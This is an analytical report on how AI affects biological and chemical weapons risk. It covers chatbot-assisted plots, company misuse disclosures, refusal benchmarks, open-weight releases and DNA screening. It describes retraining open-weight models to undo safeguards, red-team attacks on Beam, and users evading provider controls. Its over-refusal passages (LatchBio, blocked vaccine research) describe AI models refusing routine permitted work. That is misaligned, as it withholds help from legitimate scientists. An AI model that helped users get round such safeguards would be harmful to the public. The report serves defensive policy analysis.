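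### Wider access and new abilities

AI can give more people an existing ability or create a new one. Biosecurity researchers call the first effect "raising the floor", as when a graduate learns from a language model how to reproduce a known virus. They call the second "raising the ceiling", as when experts use a biological design tool to make a virus more dangerous than any now known.

AI can increase both the number of people able to attack (raising the floor) and the harm an attack could do (raising the ceiling). In Righetti's model, help with discovering more dangerous viruses barely changed the probability of an epidemic but more than tripled the expected deaths. Wider access to known methods is the more immediate concern with lone attackers, because working with a new design requires tests that one person may be unable to do.

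Design tools have already produced things that do not exist in nature. The most striking examples date from 2025, when scientists used AI to design the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not threaten people, and the scientists still had to build the designs and test which ones worked. The experiment showed that AI can design a complete working virus of a relatively simple kind, but not that the same method would work for a virus that infects humans.

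Some developers deliberately limit what these tools learn. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genomes. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to prevent the model from helping anyone design human viruses. The omission makes the model worse at predicting such sequences, but it remains useful for much other biology.

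Leaving data out of training gives limited protection when a model is open-weight, because users can train it further. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (2026) report a small experiment suggesting that coding agents weaken this protection even more by lowering the skill needed to undo it. They considered the danger from the model they tested low, since other public models were already better at some of the relevant tasks. They worry about more capable tools whose developers rely on the same precaution.

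### Agents that operate the tools

Until recently, a user of a biological design tool had to install specialised software, prepare the data and interpret the output. An AI agent can now do much of this from instructions in ordinary language. It can write the code, run the tool, examine the results and try again. Righetti and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents combined several design tools on their own to design working nanobodies, small proteins that bind to a chosen target as antibodies do.

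AI agents that run design tools blur Sandbrink's distinction between language models that help novices and design tools that help experts. An agent can run a design tool for someone who could not use it alone, and it can also let an expert try far more designs than before. The effect on experts is likely to come first, because they can tell which results are worth pursuing. A novice who receives a hundred designs still has to choose one, make it and find out whether it works.

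General models are themselves becoming good at computational biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the problems that at least one of up to five experts had solved. There were another 23 problems that none of the experts solved, and it is unclear whether those have solutions. The scoring counted only final answers, so a model could get credit for a right answer reached by poor reasoning.

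Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, gave Mythos 5 a harder test with unpublished data. The model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an undisclosed function and then design better ones. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored higher than at least 90% of them on prediction. On design, it beat three-quarters of them on average, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. The people had two to three hours, so the test shows skill at a short task rather than at a long research project.

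In another Dyno test, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Using only its own reasoning, it did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. A general chatbot can therefore sometimes do without the design tool. It can also be trained further for life science, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-5.5 described in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. That version does better than the ordinary model at useful biological work, and OpenAI rates its biological and chemical ability High but below Critical.

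Agents might also help people build new design tools. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz-1 in four months, and it matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. Righetti and colleagues think more people could do such work if agents wrote the code, including people who intend harm.

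The main limit may be data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Better coding cannot replace measurements nobody has made. But some narrow harmful abilities might need much less data, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The supply of biological data is also growing because companies and governments are paying for it to develop medicines.

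An agent that runs these tools selects which program to run next and what to do when one fails, but the goal still comes from the user, as it did with MegaSyn.

### How far laboratories run themselves

The design step produces a computer file, and a person or machine must then do the experiment. Laboratory robots have long handled repetitive jobs such as moving measured amounts of liquid. AI can now write instructions for them, as in the DNA-assembly experiment that Chan and colleagues describe. Righetti and colleagues report other early examples in which an AI plans the experiments and people do the physical work. In both arrangements, the AI can learn from the results and propose the next round of experiments.

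Full automation would be a larger change. A system that could run experiments, diagnose failures and try again without help would replace some of the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential, and would let an expert test many more designs. Righetti and colleagues treat this as a future possibility. Today's robots work best on standard procedures in laboratories that trained staff set up and maintain, so a lone beginner cannot yet use them in place of those staff.

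Automation is also likely to help organised groups before it helps individuals, because the equipment is expensive and someone has to keep it running. An individual could instead send instructions to a cloud laboratory, a company that runs experiments for remote customers. That would avoid the cost of the equipment and much of the manual work, but the company could check who the customer was and what the experiment was for.

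## Plots and covert tests involving public chatbots

Few people planning an attack could use an automated laboratory, but anyone can use a chatbot, and some attackers have. Their cases show how people who want to hurt others use chatbots, which trials cannot show because their volunteers have no such intent. But these cases were not experiments, so it is often hard to tell what the chatbot contributed and whether the person would have managed without it.

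### A dataset of twelve plots

In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, opens with this arrest. The centre identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a part. It excluded propaganda, for which extremists already use AI widely, and looked for cases where AI had helped with attacks.

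Eleven is a minimum, since a plot gets into the dataset only if it becomes public and somebody notices that AI was used. Because every plot in the dataset involved a chatbot, it can show what plotters use chatbots for, but not whether chatbots make attacks more frequent or more likely to succeed. Answering that would require comparing these plots with similar ones in which nobody used AI. As chatbots become as common as search engines, investigators will find them on more suspects' phones even if they make no difference to the plots.

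Some of the most relevant cases come from India and Nigeria. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In Nigeria, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who described strong enthusiasm for AI. Some told her that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Juelich concluded that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", but that governments and companies should take seriously the risk of terrorists seeking help with chemical and biological weapons.

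One of Juelich's examples shows that advice can fall far short of practical skill. A Boko Haram faction used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Pearl (2026) remarks in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that a reputable book on motorcycling would probably have helped as well. A lone attacker may not survive the first serious mistake, whereas an armed group can lose eighteen people and continue.

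### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

In January 2025, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that, according to officials, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. The article does not suggest that he learned anything he could not have found with a search engine, though the chatbot may have saved him time. OpenAI said it was saddened and was "committed to seeing AI tools used responsibly".

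More detail is available about the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May, because prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying material to the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus. Bartkus died when he set off a car bomb outside the clinic, and four other people were hurt. According to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025), prosecutors alleged that the two men had plotted for more than a year and consulted an AI chatbot that helped them devise recipes for explosives. In one exchange, the chatbot agreed that a possible refinement might be worth exploring.

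A search engine does not respond to a user's own ideas in this way, so the chatbot may have added some encouragement or a small improvement. It probably did not give the men their basic method, because the explosive is common and prosecutors say Park began buying large amounts of the main ingredient in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The men also ran experiments together in a garage. Investigators found several recipes at Bartkus's home, but the published account does not establish whether these came from the chatbot. All of this comes from a criminal complaint, which gives only the prosecution's side.

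The case may be more informative about motive. Both men believed that human procreation was wrong, and prosecutors say that Park went further and favoured death. A month before the attack, someone on social media asked him whether he would press a button that would wipe out a tribe and "speed up the process of extinction of life on Earth", and he answered yes. An online reply is easy to give, but this one is some evidence that the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" exist. Yet the two men had a chatbot and more than a year to prepare, and they chose a car bomb. Critics of the threat model would predict that choice, although one case cannot settle the matter.

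### A ricin plot in India

The plot closest to the threat model of individual misuse involved ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes how police from the Indian state of Gujarat stopped it in November 2025. A doctor from Hyderabad, with two younger accomplices, had allegedly turned his apartment into a makeshift laboratory on the instructions of a handler from the Islamic State's Khorasan branch. He had used search engines and at least one public chatbot to look up chemicals and possible suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the toxin.

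The doctor evidently used the chatbot for the same purpose as the search engines, so there is no sign that it gave him anything decisive. He also had a medical education and an organisation behind him, unlike the novice in the threat model. Alexe takes the account from an assessment by the company Indago Technologies, not from court records, so the description of his AI use is second-hand.

His failure does not show that chatbots are useless for this purpose, because the police interrupted him and most people who tried something similar without AI failed too. An Indian defence institute that Alexe cites counted more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made only a crude and very impure preparation.

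### The government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested chatbots in spring 2026 and released the results in November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) produced attack plans that the office judged viable. All the plans were for conventional attacks and involved no chemical or biological weapons.

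GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots put it together within hours rather than weeks or months. If so, the chatbots mainly save time. That could matter for plotters who would otherwise lose interest, as Righetti expects most to do within a few months. But the tests had no comparison group working without AI, so "weeks or months" is a judgement.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which one produced which result. The tests therefore show that all four chatbots can produce such plans, but not how often they do so or which company's chatbot does worst. In a separate test mentioned by ICCT, Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and judged that about a third of the models gave useful help. The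 two tests used different methods, so the higher rate in the first does not show that the leading chatbots are unusually permissive.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually, keep extending their safeguards and have several layers of protection. All four said they had made improvements since the spring. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, accepted that the companies were working on the problem but called misuse "a growing risk to our nation". One round of tests cannot show that the risk is growing, though the concern about conventional attacks seems fair. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada.

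The results are weaker evidence about biological weapons. Anthropic, at least, guards biology much more heavily than most other subjects, so a chatbot that produces a plan for a bombing might still refuse to help with a pathogen.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

AI companies can see attempts that never reach the police. In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in the summer of 2025, hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. According to Pearl's summary of the report, specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and ChatGPT gave patient explanations at about a high school level.

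OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It said it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible real-world dangers. The company also says its models are designed to refuse harmful requests and that it can detect and stop attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

These exchanges are evidence that real users, not only testers, got correct answers to dangerous questions, but they do not show that anyone tried to make anything. ChatGPT had several hundred million users, so the hundreds who asked were roughly one in a million. The invented example of the four-factor model uses the same figure for the share of people who *try* to make a weapon, but typing a question takes a minute and a serious attempt takes months. Some of the users may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. Others may have wanted to poison one person rather than carry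 out a mass-casualty attack.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would obstruct health researchers. Obstructing them would be a real harm, but outsiders would need to see the answers to judge whether OpenAI struck the right balance.

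On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. It is therefore unclear how many of the referrals, if any, involved people seeking biological weapons. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed signs of possible violence, and would give less detail about past mass attacks.

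### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its five biological cases all involve working scientists, several with links to state institutions or programmes. The scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and some concealed the purpose of their research. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

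The AI's contribution varied a good deal:

- Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Its investigators then found a covert service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models about another dangerous virus. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, along with some assistance with study design.
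- Claude drafted an entire grant application on a third kind of virus, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour.
- In the remaining two cases, researchers used Claude in designing or redesigning toxins, with largely medical aims. One told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of the molecules vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It also warned other AI companies and governments about the covert service. The service's operator regained access within days of the ban.

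Unlike the novice in the threat model, these people had training, laboratories and colleagues, and they might have done most of the work without Claude. Their cases better support Nelson and Hersman's view that states deserve more attention than lone terrorists. The cases also show how hard it is to infer intent from a conversation about dual-use research. Anthropic notes that thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A provider would have learned little about the programme's purpose from their questions.

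Some press coverage made the cases sound more alarming than Anthropic's own account did. In the Reuters article *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote that the company had broken up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic itself took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, and explicitly not as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. In 30 days of activity from institutions linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

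Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample. None involved a lone amateur, but the company might have dealt with one without publishing anything, or considered a crude request too unremarkable to describe.

### Why the absence of an attack proves little

As of early December 2026, AI is not publicly known to have helped anyone carry out a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties. This is only somewhat reassuring, because successful attacks would probably be rare even if AI had made them much more likely. Models have outscored virologists on written tests for less than two years. If attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance of none in two years is as follows.

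| Average rate of successful attacks | Chance of none in two years |
|---|---|
| One in 2,000 years | 99.9% |
| One in 100 years | 98% |
| One in 20 years | 90% |
| One in two years | 37% |
| One a year | 14% |

Two years without a successful attack are evidence against a rate of one a year. They hardly help to distinguish one attack every 2,000 years from one every 20, although the second rate is a hundred times higher and would be alarming if each attack could kill thousands.

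Failed and abandoned attempts would be more informative because there should be more of them, but the public learns only of those that somebody detects. The people companies and police catch are probably the careless ones. Anthropic observes that openly stated malicious intent often indicates an unsophisticated user, while a more capable one makes the work look like ordinary science. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer doesn't send questions to any company, and could fail unnoticed, as Aum did in 1990. There may therefore be more would-be attackers than the known cases suggest, and they may be more competent.

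Detected cases can also make the danger look greater than it is. A company may flag a question about poison that came from a novelist, and a prosecutor may mention a chatbot that gave the defendant no new information. Even after a successful attack, investigators might be unable to tell whether an AI had helped, particularly if the attacker had used a model offline and destroyed the computer.

OpenAI could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing how many of its 200 referrals concerned chemical or biological weapons, and how many of the people in those cases had gone on to buy materials or begin laboratory work. The second figure would require police cooperation, but it would help separate idle questions from attempts.

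## How well the barriers hold

An attacker who relied on an AI would first face the safeguards in the model and the service around it, then the controls on pathogens, chemicals and DNA, and finally the public-health defences that limit the harm from a release. Companies can also ban accounts or call the police, but only after a user has asked for something alarming.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them and for answering harmless ones. Large providers also use classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check the question and the answer and can block either. The provider can tighten a classifier at any time without retraining the model.

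The broadest measurement is SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 398 dangerous questions that a public chatbot should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. SecureBio tested 52 models on them. The models' refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the lowest rate was 75%.

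These results suggest that safety reduces usefulness less than one might expect. When Google added blocks around Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it answered as many harmless ones as before. Most of the harmless questions that cautious models refused were close to a dangerous subject, so SecureBio thinks defining the boundary more clearly would help. Safeguards can also weaken without notice. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse on the dangerous questions at the end of the same three months than at the start.

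Scientists increasingly give an AI whole tasks rather than single questions, and safeguards seem to obstruct legitimate work more in these tasks. The biology software company LatchBio tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on routine analyses and on fictional projects with a hidden hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on the routine work, and that leading models missed many of the hazards. It attributes part of the problem to safeguards that react to the wording of a request. This probably affects virologists most, because their ordinary vocabulary sounds alarming.

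Testers have repeatedly defeated the safeguards of leading models, and some companies pay outsiders to find weaknesses before malicious users do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), OpenAI's latest competition offers up to $50,000 to anyone who can get past all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Refusals probably stop casual users much more reliably than persistent ones.

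### Monitoring accounts

A user who gets a harmful answer may still lose their account, because providers look for suspicious patterns and investigate them. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The company's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

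A weapons project can continue after an AI company bans the people running it. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners, but the group had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. A Chinese user whom the company also banned had been running another model on an internal network. Both cases involved conventional weapons, for which Anthropic has since added new classifiers.

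Monitoring also has to pick out a few attackers from a large number of honest users. Suppose that one biology user in a million is planning an attack, and that a monitoring system flags 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would probably flag the one attacker, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Banning everyone flagged would seriously harm science, so people have to review the cases, and a reviewer may not be able to tell a plot from a research project.

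Combining information from different companies might help detect misuse. An AI company sees a question and a DNA seller sees an order, and each may look innocent on its own. An August 2026 report by RAND proposes pooling this kind of information, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Companies would presumably have to share more about their customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

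### Fuller access for verified researchers

Some knowledge is too dangerous to give to everybody but valuable to scientists who work on disease. SecureBio put 149 of its 398 dangerous questions in this category. It thinks a model should refuse to answer them for the general public but answer them for researchers whose identity and work have been verified. OpenAI has such a scheme, called Trusted Access, and Anthropic follows the same principle by offering one model in two versions, the public Fable and the less restricted Mythos.

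Verification should work well against the novice in the threat model, who has no laboratory or employer to vouch for them. It would do little against a trusted insider. Bruce Ivins, if he sent the anthrax letters, would presumably have passed verification.

Honest researchers may also fail to qualify, or not know that they need to apply. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber of about three years complains that ChatGPT blocked ordinary academic work and then referred them to the scheme. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* is by someone who was designing a vaccine against Lassa fever after Nigeria's government had called for one. It asks what should happen when safeguards against biological harm restrict work meant to prevent disease. These two complaints do not show how common the problem is, but a small laboratory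 in a poor country may find it harder to prove its credentials than a famous university, even where the need for vaccines is greater.

### Removing hazardous material before training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. If this works, a user who gets past the model's refusals has less to uncover. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, which have no provider to filter questions.

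As with Evo 2, however, users can train an open-weight model on the data its developer left out, so Righetti and colleagues conclude that leaving data out slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. They recommend verified access for the most powerful tools and stronger physical checks, such as DNA screening, which are harder for a coding agent to get around. They would also restrict access to the most worrying new datasets to keep adversaries from training models on them.

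Removing dangerous material from a model's training data affects honest users more permanently than a refusal does. A provider can switch off a filter for a verified virologist, but it has to train the model again to add knowledge that was left out. Deciding what to remove is also difficult, because so much of virology is dual-use.

### Why open-weight models are different

A closed model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider controls everything between the question and the answer. People who download an open-weight model do not have to run the developer's classifiers, and no provider monitors their use. The download includes the model's refusal training, but this is stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned, so further training can change it.

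If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep it, so a mistake in the assessment before release is permanent.

In July 2026, SecureBio estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind closed models in capability. If the gap is similar in biology, safeguards on closed models delay people's access to a new ability by only a few months, unless the developers of open-weight models also withhold it.

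Scores on biology tests suggest that the difference between open-weight and closed models is small there too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 13 open-weight models scored between 48% and 61% on questions about human pathogens, compared with 31% for experts. The highest score among them on the part of the Virology Capabilities Test that needs no images was 56%. Mythos 5.1, a closed model, scored 58% on Anthropic's version of the test, though the questions may not have been the same.

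Open-weight models refuse less often. In SecureBio's July study, none refused as many as half of the dangerous questions. Reflection, the American company that makes Beam, ran the same test in November and found higher refusal rates for three models: 77% for Muse Glimmer, 65% for Beam and 61% for GPT-OSS-120B. The other ten refused at most 36%. GPT-OSS-120B came out in 2025, so SecureBio either left it out or scored it differently.

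Many developers of specialised biological models do not test them for danger. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run safety tests before release, but according to Righetti and colleagues, fewer than 2.5% of releases have had them.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that a model's developer should be responsible only for its marginal risk. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, withholding another inconveniences honest users without stopping attackers, who can use the existing one. Openness also lets clinics keep patient data in-house, makes small companies less dependent on a few large ones, and allows outside researchers to examine the model for faults. Reflection argues that this scrutiny makes models safer.

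Ignoring what is already available would exaggerate the effect of a new release, so the argument is sound if the new model is no more useful to an attacker than the old one. That is hard to measure, and an equal score on an exam does not prove it. A model that is cheaper to run may also put the same ability within reach of more people. Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many comparable models, though at about 500 billion parameters it is still far too large for an ordinary home computer.

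Critics also point out that open-weight releases make other companies' safeguards less valuable. SecureBio thinks even the strongest protection on a closed model offers "little practical security" if a capable and permissive open-weight model is freely available. Supporters can argue that once such a model is out, one more release adds little risk, but critics still worry about the first release.

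### Beam compared with Kimi K3

Reflection released Beam in November 2026 under a licence that lets anyone modify it. The company rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. It based the rating partly on a small trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, which was already public.

Twenty people without a scientific education took part, ten with each model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model, and did no laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria.

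| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

The difference was not statistically significant. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total, and without that person the two groups would have had similar scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges its small sample but concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

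That conclusion needs a comparison with people who had no AI, which the trial lacked. The omission matters less for Beam's average score, because nobody can score below zero and people without AI could have averaged at most 0.4 points lower. But an average is a poor measure of rare successes, which are what matter in this threat model. If one user in ten could do with Beam what one person did with Kimi K3, a group of ten would still contain no such user about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

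The choice of participants also limits what the trial can show. Amodei worries about people with a degree in another science, not people with no scientific education. A task so hard that almost everyone scores zero is a poor way to compare two models, and participants with more training might have revealed a difference.

It is also unclear why Beam's users did worse. Beam scored at least as high as Kimi K3 on both of the relevant virology exams, but it refused 65% of the dangerous questions on SecureBio's test, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. If refusals explain part of the difference in the trial, an attacker could remove that part by retraining Beam to stop refusing.

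Reflection also had an outside company, Gray Swan, attack Beam's safeguards with an automated system. The attacks seldom obtained harmful biological or chemical help and got past the safeguards in fewer than half of the scenarios. These results count in Beam's favour, but they apply only to the model as released. Reflection had removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the training data, but left filtering for specific dangers such as weapons to future models.

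The evidence makes it plausible that Beam added little to the danger from models that anyone could already download, but it does not show that those models are safe. Reflection is already training a larger model and says that wet-lab trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

### How "no worse than what is out" can ratchet upward

Judging each model against the latest public one allows risk to build up. Suppose developers are allowed to release a model that is up to 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, because nobody can detect so small a difference. After ten such releases, the latest model could be 63% more useful than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no release was noticeably more dangerous than the one before. A trial with 20 people would miss steps much larger than 5%.

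The baseline can also rise in larger jumps. If one careless company publishes a far more dangerous model, every other company can match it and truthfully report no marginal risk, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the standard for the rest. Nobody can lower the baseline again, because the published model can't be recalled.

One remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline, such as what people can achieve with the internet but no AI. Developers' capability thresholds are meant to do roughly this. A developer could still consider what is already public when deciding whether to release a model, but it would also have to report the total increase over the baseline. The drawback is that a company might have to withhold a useful model even though withholding it would not stop anyone. This is easier to justify for the first model of its kind than for the tenth.

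### Controls on pathogens and chemicals

An attacker who gets good advice still needs materials. According to *ScholarPeer*'s summary, RAND argues that cutting off information and materials may be enough to stop a lone attacker with little training, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but that the threat required several layers of defence.

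Layers help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If an AI's safeguards, the controls on materials and the police each independently stopped 80% of attackers, only 0.8% would get past all three. If an open-weight model made the AI's safeguards irrelevant, five times as many would succeed, but the other two layers would still stop 96%. In practice the layers are not fully independent, since a person competent enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the next.

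In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service notes that no other overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security has enforceable penalties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the main treaty on chemicals, nearly every country has banned chemical weapons and accepts inspections of industries that handle certain ingredients. Controls on purchases should work better against chemical weapons than biological ones, because chemical weapons require more material.

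There is little public evidence on how often these barriers stop an attack, partly because a person who gives up leaves no record. The controls also depend on enforcement. Congress let a programme for securing American chemical plants against terrorists lapse in July 2023 and had not restored it two years later. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends, among other measures, enforcing the existing protections for materials and equipment, which may be cheaper than creating new ones.

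Governments can also limit the creation of new dangerous organisms. In July, the American government issued ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which states that research that makes a pathogen more dangerous "should not be supported domestically or internationally". The policy applies when scientists plan to make something they designed on a computer, but it generally does not prohibit purely computational work. It could reduce the number of dangerous strains and publications that others might exploit, but it could also prevent research that would have helped people prepare for a natural pandemic.

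### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening is a promising way to stop an attack, because an AI can supply a sequence as text but cannot turn it into physical DNA. Honest customers face some paperwork and an occasional delay.

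Epstein, Williams and Sharkey report in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) that DNA synthesis companies began to take precautions after scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and had screening software by the middle of that decade. Screening is still far from universal. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want legitimate customers to have cheap, easy access, and want enough secrecy that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers have weak screening.

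In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to design altered versions of harmful proteins, and existing screening programs did not reliably recognise them. The researchers then helped to repair the programs before any attacker was known to have used the weakness. The repairs improved detection but did not make it perfect. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been harmful.

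Screening will need further repairs. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers this well beyond today's AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, an experimental method that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA company could then recognise where a design came from. The mark helps only if the maker of the design tool includes it, so it cannot replace checks on the sequence itself.

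American rules are becoming stricter. The White House's 2024 policy, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told scientists with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that followed its practices, but relied largely on suppliers' own word. A new policy of 5 November 2026 requires independent checks. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

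- Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the screening programs and sets the standards.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and report suspicious orders that they cannot resolve.
- New DNA-making machines must refuse jobs that an approved program has not cleared.

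A scientist who violates the policy can lose their funding and up to five years of eligibility, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover private buyers, and the person in the threat model is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone rather than run two systems, but they are not required to. The surveyed experts who thought safeguards and screening would remove most of the added risk from AI assumed that all sellers would be legally required to screen. As of December 2026, there is no such requirement.

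*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that experts interviewed about the new US rules on synthetic DNA were cautiously positive. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the rules to make misuse harder but also to add a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only in the United States and that there are ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

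Many in the gene synthesis industry want a law requiring every company to screen, partly because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the expense. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), with support from members of the industry's own screening consortium. Several bills are before Congress. One would require every company that sells to American customers to screen and to undergo audits and mock attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

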